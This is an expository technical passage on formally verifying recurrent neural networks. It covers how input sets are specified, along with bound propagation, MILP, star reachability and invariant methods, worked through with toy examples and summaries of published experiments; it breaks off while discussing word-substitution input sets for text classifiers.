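# Specifying feasible input sequences for formal verification of recurrent neural networks

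## What it means to verify a recurrent network over feasible inputs

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Engineers use such networks for text and speech, for forecasting, and for controllers that have to act on more than the latest sensor reading. At time step t the network takes the current input x_t and the summary h_{t−1} from the step before, and computes

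h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b).

W_x and W_h are weight matrices fixed after training, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h_t is the hidden state, and a further layer turns it into the output. The best-known variants, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), add gates, which are learned factors that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. They also compute the new state from the old state and the current input.

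A recurrent network's hidden state h_t depends on h_{t−1}, which depends on h_{t−2}, and so on, so its output at any step depends on every input so far. To describe how the network responds to one input, we must also specify the inputs that came before it.

Formal verification means proving that a network's output satisfies a given property for every input in a set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For a recurrent network, each input is a sequence x_1, ..., x_T, where the number of steps T is called the horizon. The set S of sequences to be checked is called the input set. The property is usually an inequality on the output, such as a limit that a control signal must not exceed. A verifier is a program that determines whether the property holds for every sequence in S.

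An answer is guaranteed only if the horizon is finite. Bollig (2026) proves in *Verification of Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whether there is a string of any length that scores at least one half. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that, for networks that control an agent, an algorithm can answer every question about a fixed number of steps, but no algorithm can answer every question about an unlimited future. Some questions about an unlimited future can still be answered with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step leaves, though finding one is hard in practice.

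### A network small enough to check by hand

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy network that is useful here. It reads one number per step and keeps one number as its hidden state. All weights are 1, b is 0 and h_0 = 0, so that

h_1 = ReLU(x_1) and h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + x_2).

The nominal input sequence is (1, 2), and each entry may be off by up to 1 in either direction, so x_1 lies in [0, 2] and x_2 in [1, 3]. Then h_1 lies in [0, 2] and h_2 in [1, 5]. Marzari and Marchesini ask whether the output stays positive, and it does, since its smallest value is 1.

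The stricter property h_2 ≤ 4.5 is false, because the sequence (2, 3) gives h_2 = 5. The verifier should report a violation and return (2, 3) as the counterexample.

### How a verifier gets its answer

Bound propagation takes relatively little computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer and time step by time step. In interval propagation, the simplest form, the bounds are plain numbers, so adding [0, 2] and [1, 3] gives [1, 5]. The result is an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly some that it can't. A verifier that works this way is sound, meaning that it never declares a property proved when the property is false on the input set. It is not complete, meaning that it can't settle every question even with enough time, because interval propagation has to return "unknown" whenever the computed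 range extends past the limit.

A small network in Hosseini and colleagues' paper shows how far an over-approximation can extend beyond the values a network can actually reach. At each step the network reads two numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, where the subscripts number the coordinates of one input. It computes y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), then adds y_1 − y_2 to a running total z, which it cuts off at zero. Since x_2 − x_1 can never exceed x_1 + x_2, the total stays at zero. Interval propagation puts y_1 in [0, 1] and y_2 in [0, 2] and treats the two as unrelated, so it admits y_1 = 1 together with y_2 = 0. The upper bound on z therefore grows by 1 per step. By step 3 it is 3, so interval propagation cannot prove the true statement z ≤ 2. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes this as a general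 problem with recurrent networks, because the error at one step enters the next through the recurrent connection and errors accumulate over time. Its method splits the input range of selected neurons in two, at the time steps that matter most for the property. ReLU is linear on each piece, so the error at that neuron disappears.

The exact method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which a solver searches for values of real and integer variables that satisfy a list of linear constraints. To put a recurrent network in that form, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) first unrolls it for a fixed sequence length, stacking one copy of the recurrent step per time step. The result is a feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers, and the paper proves that it gives the same output as the original network on every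 sequence of that length. The paper gives two ways to unroll the network. One multiplies all the inputs by the input weight matrix W_x at the start and feeds each result into the stack at its time step. The other carries the raw inputs through the layers and multiplies each by W_x at its time step.

Each ReLU then becomes four inequalities with one binary variable δ. If the neuron's incoming sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) force its output y to equal z when δ = 1 and 0 when δ = 0. The verifier adds the constraints on the inputs and the negation of the property, and the solver searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Hosseini and colleagues run bound propagation first, because a neuron whose sum can't change sign needs no binary variable. In the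 toy network neither sum can be negative, so both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged and h_2 = x_1 + x_2.

For ReLU networks this is both sound and complete, but it can be slow. A layer of 32 hidden units over 20 steps may need 640 binary variables, and in the worst case each one doubles the search. A general method that avoids this growth is unlikely to exist, because the problem is already NP-hard for feed-forward ReLU networks. Bollig shows this with a network that counts how many clauses of a logical formula a given assignment satisfies. LSTMs and GRUs are harder to verify because their gates use sigmoid and tanh functions, which no finite set of straight pieces can reproduce exactly. Bollig presents a proof that a general decision procedure for networks with such functions would settle Tarski's open question of whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Verifiers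 for gated networks therefore enclose the curves between straight lines, which over-approximates the network's behavior.

### Three sets that ought to agree

So far S has simply been given. In an application there is a fact of the matter about which sequences can occur, and S is somebody's attempt to write it down. Three sets are then in play:

- F, the feasible input sequences, which can actually occur where the network is used;
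- S, the input set that somebody wrote down;
- V, the combinations of inputs and hidden states that the verifier's calculation allows for.

A proof applies to the deployed network only if V covers everything in F. A sound verifier guarantees that V covers everything in S. No verifier can check from the weights whether S covers F, because that depends on the world outside the network.

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are the amounts of water that a plant draws from a tank in two successive hours, and the tank holds 4 units and nobody refills it in between. Then x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4 in every sequence that can occur. Since h_2 = x_1 + x_2, h_2 is at most 4 on those sequences, so the property h_2 ≤ 4.5 holds after all.

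If an engineer specifies only the two ranges and leaves out the tank, S is larger than F. A complete verifier will then return (2, 3), and the network does output 5 on that sequence. But the plant would need 5 units from a tank of 4, so this is a spurious counterexample, a reported violation that no feasible input sequence produces. Running the network on (2, 3) only confirms the violation, so the engineer has to know about the tank to recognize that the counterexample is spurious.

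The limit can be written into the query as a constraint. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes an input set in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, as a list of linear constraints on the inputs, so x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4 can be added as one more line. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's yearly contest uses the same format for all tools, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a formal semantics, so that a query has one exact meaning. A query written this way defines S exactly but doesn't determine how closely a given verifier's V will follow it.

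### Why stating the limit may change nothing

A verifier that uses interval propagation still returns 5 when given the limit, because it first reduces the permitted sequences to a separate range for each input. The range of x_1 is still [0, 2], because (2, 2) is allowed, and the range of x_2 is still [1, 3], because (1, 3) is allowed. These ranges are the same as before, so the limit has no effect on the calculation. At the second step the verifier adds [0, 2] to [1, 3] and gets [1, 5]. The upper end comes from pairing h_1 = 2 with x_2 = 3. But h_1 can be 2 only if x_1 was 2, and then the tank has 2 units left, so x_2 is at most 2.

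Marzari and Marchesini write the general recursion as H_t = {f(h, x) | h ∈ H_{t−1}, x ∈ X_t}, where f is the network's step, X_t the range of the input at step t and H_t the resulting set of hidden states. The recursion pairs every hidden state with every input. If the inputs at different steps are independent, it is exact, and any overapproximation comes from enclosing the sets in boxes afterwards. If an earlier input restricts a later one, the recursion includes pairs that no permitted sequence produces. Marzari and Marchesini, who study the harder case of agents whose past depends on their own decisions, conclude that precision depends on which combinations of hidden values can occur, not on tighter bounds. The tank example supports this for bounds on single quantities, since the ranges [0, 2] and [1, 3] are already as tight as they can be.

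A verifier can keep the link in several ways. In a MILP, it adds one row, x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4. The solver then maximises x_1 + x_2 and finds 4, which proves the property. Linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron by a linear expression in the inputs instead of by a number, gives h_2 ≤ x_1 + x_2. The maximum of this expression is 4 if the last step uses both the ranges and the limit, but 5 if it uses the ranges alone, which is too loose to prove the property.

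Even plain intervals are enough if the verifier splits the input set into pieces and recomputes the ranges on each. For example, it can split the range of x_1 into [0, 1], [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2]. On the first piece x_2 can reach 3, so the sum is at most 4. On the second x_2 can also reach 3, so the bound is 4.5. On the third the tank limits x_2 to 2.5, so the bound is again 4.5. Together these bounds prove the property, which the unsplit intervals could not. In general, a piece of width w gives a bound of at most 4 + w, so a stricter property needs smaller pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

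Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, build the link between hidden state and input into the sets. They represent each set as a hybrid zonotope, which describes its points through continuous factors between −1 and 1 and binary factors equal to −1 or 1, all subject to linear equations. To combine the set for the old hidden state with the set for the current input, they take a "constrained product", which keeps the equations the two sets share. The result is always a subset of the set of all pairs, which interval propagation would use. For the tank, it contains only the pairs with h_1 + x_2 ≤ 4. Zhang and Xu developed the method for closed loops, in which the network's output becomes its next input, so the links they keep come from the loop and not from a stated limit. The exact version needs binary factors for every ReLU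 that may switch, but a user can cap their number by accepting some over-approximation.

When V is larger than S, a careful verifier returns "unknown", and the only harm is lost time. Some other algorithms can report a failure that doesn't exist. Hosseini and colleagues disprove claims of the form "the system eventually reaches its goal" by searching for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat forever. The search checks whether the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step. If the sets are over-approximated, the overlap may consist entirely of states that never occur, so they allow the search only with exact MILP sets.

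V can also be smaller than S, which makes the method unsound. Random testing is the familiar example, since its V contains only the sequences someone ran. On the toy network without the tank, the failing sequences fill a triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs. The triangle has an area of 1/8, about 3% of the square's area of 4, and twenty random runs miss it slightly more than half the time.

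### A limit that is too low

Omitting feasible sequences from S does more damage than including infeasible ones, because the verifier can then prove a property that fails in the plant. Suppose the engineer again writes x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4, but the tank actually holds 5 units. The verifier computes a maximum of 4 and reports that the property holds, which is correct for S. But a 5-unit tank rules out nothing in the original ranges, so the sequence (2, 3) can occur, and the network then outputs 5, which violates the property. A spurious counterexample gives someone who knows the plant a concrete sequence to examine and reject, whereas a proof over too small an S gives them no such sequence.

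Now suppose that the tank holds 4 units and the engineer mistypes the limit as 0.5. Since x_2 is never below 1, no sequence satisfies x_1 + x_2 ≤ 0.5, and S is empty. The verifier proves h_2 ≤ 4.5. It would also prove h_2 ≤ −100, and h_2 > 4.5 for good measure. This is a vacuous proof, one that succeeds because the input set is empty or leaves out the cases that matter. It follows directly from the usual definition of a violation, which Marzari and colleagues state as the existence of an input in S whose output is unsafe. An empty set contains no such input. (They also give a second definition, for methods that compute sets of outputs: the policy violates the property if the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe region. The empty set lies inside every region, so a tool that took this one literally would call every property violated.)

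A MILP solver reports that the constraints have no solution both when it has proved the property and when the input constraints contradict each other. Running the solver once without the negated property, to find any sequence in S, distinguishes the two cases. This check detects that a limit of 0.5 leaves S empty. It would not detect the problem with a limit of 1, which admits only the sequence (0, 1), on which h_2 = 1 and the property is trivially true. A better test is to count how many sequences recorded at the plant are in S.

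The typing error may not affect interval propagation. A version that uses only the two ranges returns 5 whether the limit is 4, 0.5 or missing. Verifiers that use a constraint more faithfully are more affected by errors in it.

### Who supplies the constraint

People often build the input set from data by taking a recorded sequence and letting each entry vary within a range, which is how the toy example got its ranges around (1, 2). Marzari and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of one nominal state, wide enough to allow for sensor noise, as the typical input set when the analysis covers a single decision of a trained agent. Separate ranges for each time step cannot represent the fact that the tank is running low.

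A designer can state explicitly which inputs are feasible. Examples of such rules are the tank limit, a list of permitted synonyms for the words of a sentence, and an automaton that fixes the order in which symbols may appear. A rule can link distant time steps, but its accuracy depends on what the designer knows and whether they write it down correctly.

When a network's actions affect what it reads next, nobody can list the input sequences in advance. Akintunde and colleagues therefore supply a model of the environment, with a set of starting states, a function that gives the next state after each action, and another that gives what the network observes in each state. Running the model and network together produces the input sequences. Their method requires both functions to be piecewise linear or to have piecewise-linear approximations.

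The constraint can also be learned, for instance with a neural network that generates inputs resembling real ones. Marzari and Marchesini constrain the hidden states directly. They record the hidden states that occur while an agent trains, fit a classifier to identify feasible ones, and test the agent only on those the classifier accepts. This gives an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, with an error margin that has to allow for the classifier's mistakes.

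## Small changes to a recorded sequence, and inputs held within fixed ranges

The easiest input set to write down starts from one recorded sequence and allows a small error at every step. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) used such sets to provide what they believed were the first robustness guarantees for recurrent classifiers, including LSTMs and GRUs. Earlier work had mostly produced attacks, which are programs that look for a small change that fools a network. An earlier robustness score, CLEVER, estimated how large such a change must be but did not guarantee the estimate.

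Let r_1, ..., r_T be the recorded sequence. The input set contains every sequence x_1, ..., x_T in which each x_t lies in a ball of radius ε around r_t, with the same ε at every time step. Distance can be measured as the largest change in any one coordinate (the L∞ norm), which makes each ball a box, or as straight-line distance (the L2 norm), which makes it round. The property to verify is that the network gives every sequence in the set the same label as the recording. The smallest ε at which this fails is the minimum adversarial distortion. Finding it would require exact verification, which can be very slow, so Ko and colleagues instead compute a certified radius, a value of ε up to which the label provably cannot change.

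### Carrying linear bounds back through time

The verifier runs bound propagation forward through the sequence to get a range [l, u] for each neuron's incoming sum at each step, then encloses the activation function between two straight lines on that range. Lin and Hong, who build on these bounds, use two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) for a ReLU whose range includes zero. The upper line meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin.

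Next the verifier works backward from the output. The score of a label is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h_T, plus a constant. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each coordinate by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. What remains is linear in x_T and h_{T−1}. It then replaces h_{T−1} in the same way, and continues back to the first step. The end product is an inequality

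score ≤ a_1·x_1 + ... + a_T·x_T + c,

in which the vectors a_t and the number c are known. By Hölder's inequality, the largest value of the right-hand side on the input set is

a_1·r_1 + ... + a_T·r_T + c + ε(‖a_1‖ + ... + ‖a_T‖).

Here ‖a_t‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a_t's coordinates if the input balls are boxes, and the Euclidean length of a_t if they are round. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound on a score. If the lower bound for the recording's label exceeds the upper bound for every other label, every sequence in the set gets the same label as the recording.

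The toy network from the introduction, h_1 = ReLU(x_1) and h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + x_2), is small enough to follow by hand. With (0, 2) as the recording and ε = 1, the property to prove is that h_2 stays above zero. Since x_1 lies in [−1, 1], the lower line for the first ReLU is h_1 ≥ x_1/2. The second ReLU's input is always positive, so h_2 = h_1 + x_2 ≥ x_1/2 + x_2. This is at least 2 − (1/2 + 1) = 1/2, which proves the property, although the true minimum of h_2 is 1. For other values of ε, the lower bound is 2 − 3ε/2, which reaches zero at ε = 4/3, the certified radius. The true minimum is 2 − ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2, the minimum distortion. Any failing sequence that an attack finds at distance d shows that the minimum distortion is at most d.

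An LSTM needs more than lines. Besides the hidden state it carries a cell state c_t, and it updates the two by

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t are sigmoids of weighted sums of x_t and h_{t−1}, and g_t is the tanh of another such sum. Every step therefore contains three products of quantities that all depend on the input, and Ko and colleagues call this "cross-nonlinearity".

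The product of two varying numbers is a surface, so the verifier must bound it with planes instead of the lines it used before. Suppose one coordinate f of the forget gate lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the old cell value c lies in [1, 2]. Because (0.6 − f)(c − 1) can't be negative, f·c ≤ 0.6c + f − 0.6, and the right-hand side is linear in f and c. This bound is exact at three corners of the rectangle and 0.2 too high at the fourth, where f = 0.4 and c = 2. After the verifier replaces the products with planes, the backward pass continues as before, but each cell introduces three such errors at every step.

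### What a ball around each step admits and leaves out

The errors contribute ε‖a_1‖ + ... + ε‖a_T‖ to the formula for the largest score. The verifier picks the worst error at each step independently of the errors at neighboring steps. Ko and colleagues compare equal radii at all steps to camera noise, which is a fair comparison when the noise is independent from frame to frame, but in many other signals the errors at different steps are related.

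Suppose a thermometer on a large metal tank records 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. With ε = 0.5, the input set includes 20.5, 20.5, 22.5, 22.5, even though no large tank stays at one temperature, jumps two degrees and then stays still again. If the heating had started one step later, the thermometer would have read 20, 20, 21, 22. The input set excludes this ordinary sequence because three of its readings differ from the recording by a full degree. Raising ε to 1 would include it, but would also allow jumps of three degrees between consecutive readings.

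An input set of this kind can therefore include infeasible sequences and exclude feasible ones. A failure on the staircase sequence would be a spurious counterexample, while verification would miss a failure on the delayed sequence. The same problem arises with speech, because saying a word a little more slowly soon produces features far from those recorded at the same time step.

Certified radii are also hard to compare between sequences of different lengths. If each of T steps may move by up to ε in Euclidean distance, the whole sequence may move by up to ε√T, which is 6.7ε for 45 steps. Ko and colleagues allow a different radius at each step, so one can certify a network against changes to a single frame while the rest stay fixed. They were thinking of text, where an attacker would rather change one word than all of them.

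### Changing the sound instead of the features

A more realistic set can come from placing the ball around the sound wave instead of around the features the network reads. Speech classifiers rarely read the wave directly. A typical front end cuts it into short overlapping frames, applies a Fourier transform to each, squares the magnitudes, adds them up within frequency bands and takes logarithms. The recurrent network then reads one feature vector per frame. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built special over-approximations for this preprocessing, so that their verifier, Prover, can follow a change in the sound through to the label. They describe their work as the first study to certify a speech classifier.

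Applying small changes to the sound wave instead of the feature vectors rules out some impossible inputs, because a ball around each feature vector contains vectors that no sound produces. Neighbouring frames also overlap, so one sample of the sound wave can affect two feature vectors. A verifier that expresses its bounds in terms of the sound can preserve this dependence, whereas separate balls around the feature vectors discard it. The input set still excludes the same word spoken more slowly, because a small change to each sample does not stretch the word.

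Ryou and colleagues tighten the analysis of the network itself by looking for closer-fitting planes to bound the LSTM's products. They find good candidate planes by combining sampling and optimization, then use Fermat's theorem (a smooth function has an interior maximum or minimum only where its slope is zero) to ensure that the planes are sound. They also keep several enclosures for each neuron and use gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the given property. They report proofs for image, speech and motion-sensor classifiers that earlier methods could not handle.

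### One bound for every time step

Backward bounds and unrolled networks both require more computation as the number of time steps grows. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids this growth by looking for an invariant, here a formula that bounds the hidden state at every step.

The running example is again the toy network, this time with an input between −3 and 3 at each of five steps. The task is to check whether its output can reach 16. The proposed invariant is that the value carried into step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at the first step, where the network carries in 0. If it holds at step t, the network adds at most 3 and so carries at most 3t into step t + 1, as the invariant requires. After five steps the output is therefore at most 15, so it cannot reach 16.

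To do this automatically, Jacoby and colleagues cut the recurrent connection. The hidden state becomes an ordinary input to a feed-forward network of the same size, which also takes the time t as an input. An existing verifier for feed-forward networks can then check whether the invariant still holds after one step, and then whether the invariant implies the property. The method searches for a lower and an upper slope for each hidden neuron. It uses binary search when there is only one neuron, and a MILP solver that proposes all the slopes together when several neurons affect one another. If the final check fails, the method returns only "unknown", because the verifier may have combined a time, a hidden state and an input that never occur together.

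The method also limits which input conditions an engineer can specify. The cut-open network takes one step's input at a time, so the input set must be defined by a condition on each step separately. The condition may be a fixed range or one that changes with time, such as "between 4t and 5t". The query cannot express a rule that links two steps, like the limit on the tank of water.

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to tell 20 speakers apart, using a public collection of English voice recordings. The networks have one or two recurrent layers with two, four or eight hidden neurons each, followed by five ordinary layers. The test inputs were 25 random vectors of 40 numbers rather than recordings. Each vector was held constant for the whole sequence, and every coordinate could then change by up to 0.01 at every step, a figure they write "was selected arbitrarily". The property to verify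 was that the label ranked second on the unchanged input would not score higher than the top label at the last step. With horizons from 2 to 20, this came to 2,850 queries.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and left 931 open. The median query took 5.39 seconds and the slowest took 5,701. On a smaller network, a query over 180 steps took 2.5 seconds, while an exact tool based on Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. The invariants therefore avoid most of the extra computation that long sequences require, but they lose precision. On the network with eight hidden neurons, RnnVerify proved all 25 inputs robust over two steps, but only five over three steps and two over four or more. The bounds become looser over time because they keep rising linearly with t, while the hidden values mostly do not.

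The experiment measures how well the tool computes. Its inputs hold 40 random feature values constant for twenty steps, which real speech does not do, so these percentages don't show how well the networks would recognize a slightly distorted speaker.

### An exact check on the same inputs

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same networks, 25 vectors and error of 0.01. Its verifier represents a set of values as a star, which consists of a centre point, a list of direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far one can move in each direction. At every time step, the verifier adds the new input's directions and constraints to the existing ones, so it can trace any output value back to the inputs at every step that produced it. When a ReLU's incoming sum can be either negative or positive, the exact method splits the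 star in two.

The number of stars can double for every hidden neuron at every step, but in practice it varied widely between inputs. On the small network, one of the 25 input vectors never needed more than one star, while another needed 3 after five steps and 4,181 after twenty, which took 378 seconds. At twenty steps, the exact method was still about ten times faster on average than the tool based on unrolling.

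Jacoby and colleagues had reported that both RnnVerify and the unrolling tool proved the small network robust on every query. Tran and colleagues found failing sequences for 12 of the 25 vectors at 20 steps, yet RnnVerify still declared all 25 robust when they raised the permitted error from 0.01 to 1. The results may differ partly because the experiments tested different properties. The earlier queries tested only whether the runner-up overtakes the winner, whereas the star experiments tested whether the label changes at all, which could also happen if a third label wins. That would explain why the unrolling tool, which is exact, found no failures. But it is still suspicious that RnnVerify's verdict didn't change after a hundredfold increase in the error, and the natural check is to run the network on one of the reported counterexamples and compare all 20 scores.

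Tran and colleagues also offer an over-approximate version, which keeps a single star by replacing each split with a triangle around the two pieces of the ReLU. Computing exact ranges for the neurons is slow, so a relaxation factor sets how many neurons get only a quick estimate. On the four larger networks, the version without quick estimates proved 1,666 of 1,900 queries, against 968 for RnnVerify, which uses linear invariants. These totals are sums of the rows in their results (their text gives 1,672 and 1,241). Which method is faster depends on the network. With quick estimates throughout, the star method was sometimes several thousand times faster than RnnVerify. Without them, on a network with two recurrent layers of four neurons, it took 509 seconds per query at twenty steps, against 2.6 for RnnVerify, though it proved 21 of the 25 inputs robust and RnnVerify proved eight.

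### When an experiment fixes the inputs

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues had a better source for their input set, the protocol of a neuroscience experiment. Neuroscientists train small recurrent networks on the tasks they give to people and animals, to compare the networks with those subjects. In the random dot motion task, dots move on a screen with a slight drift to the left or right, and the subject then looks in the direction of the drift. The experimenter's protocol sets what the subject sees and when, so it also specifies the network's inputs.

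The network reads two numbers per step, the strength of the motion and a signal that it is time to answer. Both are 0 for the first 10 steps. For the next 50, the motion signal is random and the answer signal stays at 0. For the last 50, the motion signal is 0 and the answer signal is 1. The verifier can therefore compute the hidden state after the first phase exactly, and the only unknown inputs are the 50 motion values in the middle phase.

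The phases also help with the calculation. For each phase, Zhang and colleagues look for a separate invariant, which is a region of hidden states. They start from the region reached so far, apply one step, and push the region's flat faces outward until it contains the result. They repeat this until a step no longer leads outside the region. Unlike separate bounds on each neuron that grow with time, such a region can relate the seven hidden neurons to one another.

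Two claims about the network were tested. The first was that it chooses correctly if every motion value in the stimulus phase lies within a given range on one side of zero. Of 30 such ranges, the invariant method settled 27 within the 100-minute time limit, and an exact star-based tool settled 19. The claim was false for three ranges around the weakest positive signal. The second claim was that a single spike in the opposite direction does not change the choice. This was harder to settle, with the invariant method settling 23 of 48 cases and the star-based tool 29.

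Even here, the proofs cover much less than the experiment. The protocol draws each motion value from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.024 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the widest range tested runs from about 0.63 to 1.66. A single draw falls inside that range about 89% of the time. If the draws are independent, all 50 fall inside it in roughly 0.3% of trials, and the share is close to zero for weaker signals, which have narrower ranges. The input set therefore omits nearly all the feasible sequences in the third phase, although it matches them exactly in the other two.

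Zhang and colleagues also define a version of the first claim that is closer to the task. It requires only that the average motion value over the phase be large enough, and it is meant to test whether the network adds up the evidence. This condition applies to all 50 steps jointly, but their experiments use the separate ranges instead. A method that moves forward one step at a time would have to track the running total as well as the hidden state.

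### Splitting the neurons that matter most

Recent work on the original kind of input set has gone into better bounds. Lin and Hong start from the backward bounds of Ko and colleagues and, where these fail, split the range of a neuron whose incoming sum can have either sign. On the toy network, with the recording (0, 2) and ε = 1, this means treating x_1 ≥ 0 and x_1 ≤ 0 separately. In the positive case h_1 = x_1, and in the negative case h_1 = 0. Either way h_2 is at least 1, which is the true minimum, where the lines had given 1/2. (The last step has to respect the split too. If it let x_1 range over all of [−1, 1] in the positive case, the bound would drop to 0.)

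A long sequence has too many neurons to split them all. To choose, Lin and Hong compute SHAP scores, which use gradients to estimate how much each hidden neuron at each time step contributes to the score of the recording's label. They discard neurons whose sign is already certain, keep the five with the largest scores, and split the earliest of these first, because an error at an early step passes through all the later ones. The proof succeeds only if the verifier proves every branch. For tanh and sigmoid neurons, no split makes the bounding lines exact, so on LSTMs the verifier splits at the point that leaves the least area between them.

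The main tests use CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs that the networks read in 8 to 32 pieces, and MNIST strokes, a collection of handwritten digits represented as pen movements of 30 to 45 steps. For the first 50 samples of each, Lin and Hong raised ε from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001 until the unsplit bounds failed, then tried splitting at that value. The table gives the number of samples that splitting recovered out of those where the unsplit bounds had failed.

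| Data and number of steps | Activation | 16 hidden neurons | 32 hidden neurons | 64 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8 | ReLU | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 |
| CIFAR10, 8 | tanh | 35 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR10, 32 | ReLU | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| CIFAR10, 32 | tanh | 16 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| MNIST strokes, 30 | ReLU | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
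| MNIST strokes, 30 | tanh | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| MNIST strokes, 45 | ReLU | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| MNIST strokes, 45 | tanh | 16 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The gains shrink as sequences get longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. They are also easy to overrate, because a recovered sample has passed at the one value of ε where it had failed, and its certified radius may have grown by as little as 0.001.

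Verification with splitting was always slower than with the unsplit bounds. The extra time grew with sequence length and was greater for tanh, where both branches need new lines, than for ReLU. The SHAP scores are computed only once per sample, and recomputing bounds on the branches took most of the time. On small LSTMs that read MNIST digits, splitting recovered 38 of 49 samples in the best case, which used two steps, and between 8 and 15 of 50 with seven steps.

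### Whether tighter bounds repair a badly chosen input set

Better verification methods leave the input set unchanged. On the toy network, splitting raises the certified radius from 4/3 to 2. No method could raise it further, because the network outputs 0 on the sequence (0, 0). This result does not show whether the sensor could ever produce (0, 0).

Tran and colleagues used the exact star method to eliminate over-approximation on the small network, and they found real failures. But the failing sequences are slightly altered copies of a random vector held constant for twenty steps, so they show only that the network's label can change for inputs like these. Testing whether the network confuses two speakers would require starting from speech.

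Precision does help diagnose the problem. When loose bounds return "unknown", nobody can tell whether the cause is the bounds or the network. An exact method returns a sequence that a person can inspect. If its temperature stays constant and then jumps by two degrees, the missing rule is fairly obvious. The method gives no such clue about feasible sequences that the set leaves out, such as the delayed rise in temperature or the noisier trials of the dot experiment.

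Some of these verifiers could accept the missing rule, a limit on how far a reading may move between neighbouring steps. A star keeps separate variables for the inputs at every step, so the limit would add a few linear constraints, although Tran and colleagues tested only boxes. With backward bounds, a small linear program would have to replace the closed formula at the end, and the ranges computed in the forward pass would still not reflect the limit. Lin and Hong list time-correlated noise among the changes that could alter their results.

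## Sentences: word substitutions, language-model filters and self-generated input

A ball around each recorded input describes the feasible inputs poorly for a thermometer and even worse for text. A network that processes text first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its word vector or embedding, and the recurrent part then takes one vector per step as input. Any value between 20 and 21 degrees is a possible temperature, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in the space of vectors. A point halfway between the vectors for "film" and "movie" usually corresponds to no word, so the network will never receive it as input.

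Suppose the input set must cover "movie" and one replacement, "film". The smallest L∞ ball centered on "movie" that contains "film" extends the same distance in both directions along every coordinate, even those where the two words hardly differ. Each of its sides is therefore at least twice as long as the matching side of the smallest box that holds both words. With vectors of 300 numbers, a common size, the ball has at least 2^300, or about 10^90, times the volume of that box.

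Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, attacked a German-to-English translation network to make its output as long as possible. When the attack could replace every input word with any other vocabulary entry, about 10% of attempts produced more than 100 output tokens (words or pieces of words). When it could insert any vector, including those that match no word, every attempt produced more than 500. A verifier whose input set included all those vectors would find a failure every time, and most of the failures would have little bearing on sentences that people can write.

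### A list of replacements for each word

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word x_i of a recorded sentence a list L_i, which contains x_i and its permitted replacements. The input set contains every sentence that takes one word from each list. The property to verify is that the network labels all of these sentences correctly, for instance as positive or negative film reviews.

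The candidates for a list are the word's eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a vector space built to keep antonyms far apart. A language model, a program that assigns probabilities to strings of words, then removes the implausible ones. It scores a window of up to six words on either side of position i, and a candidate stays on the list if

log P(window with the candidate) ≥ log P(original window) − 5.

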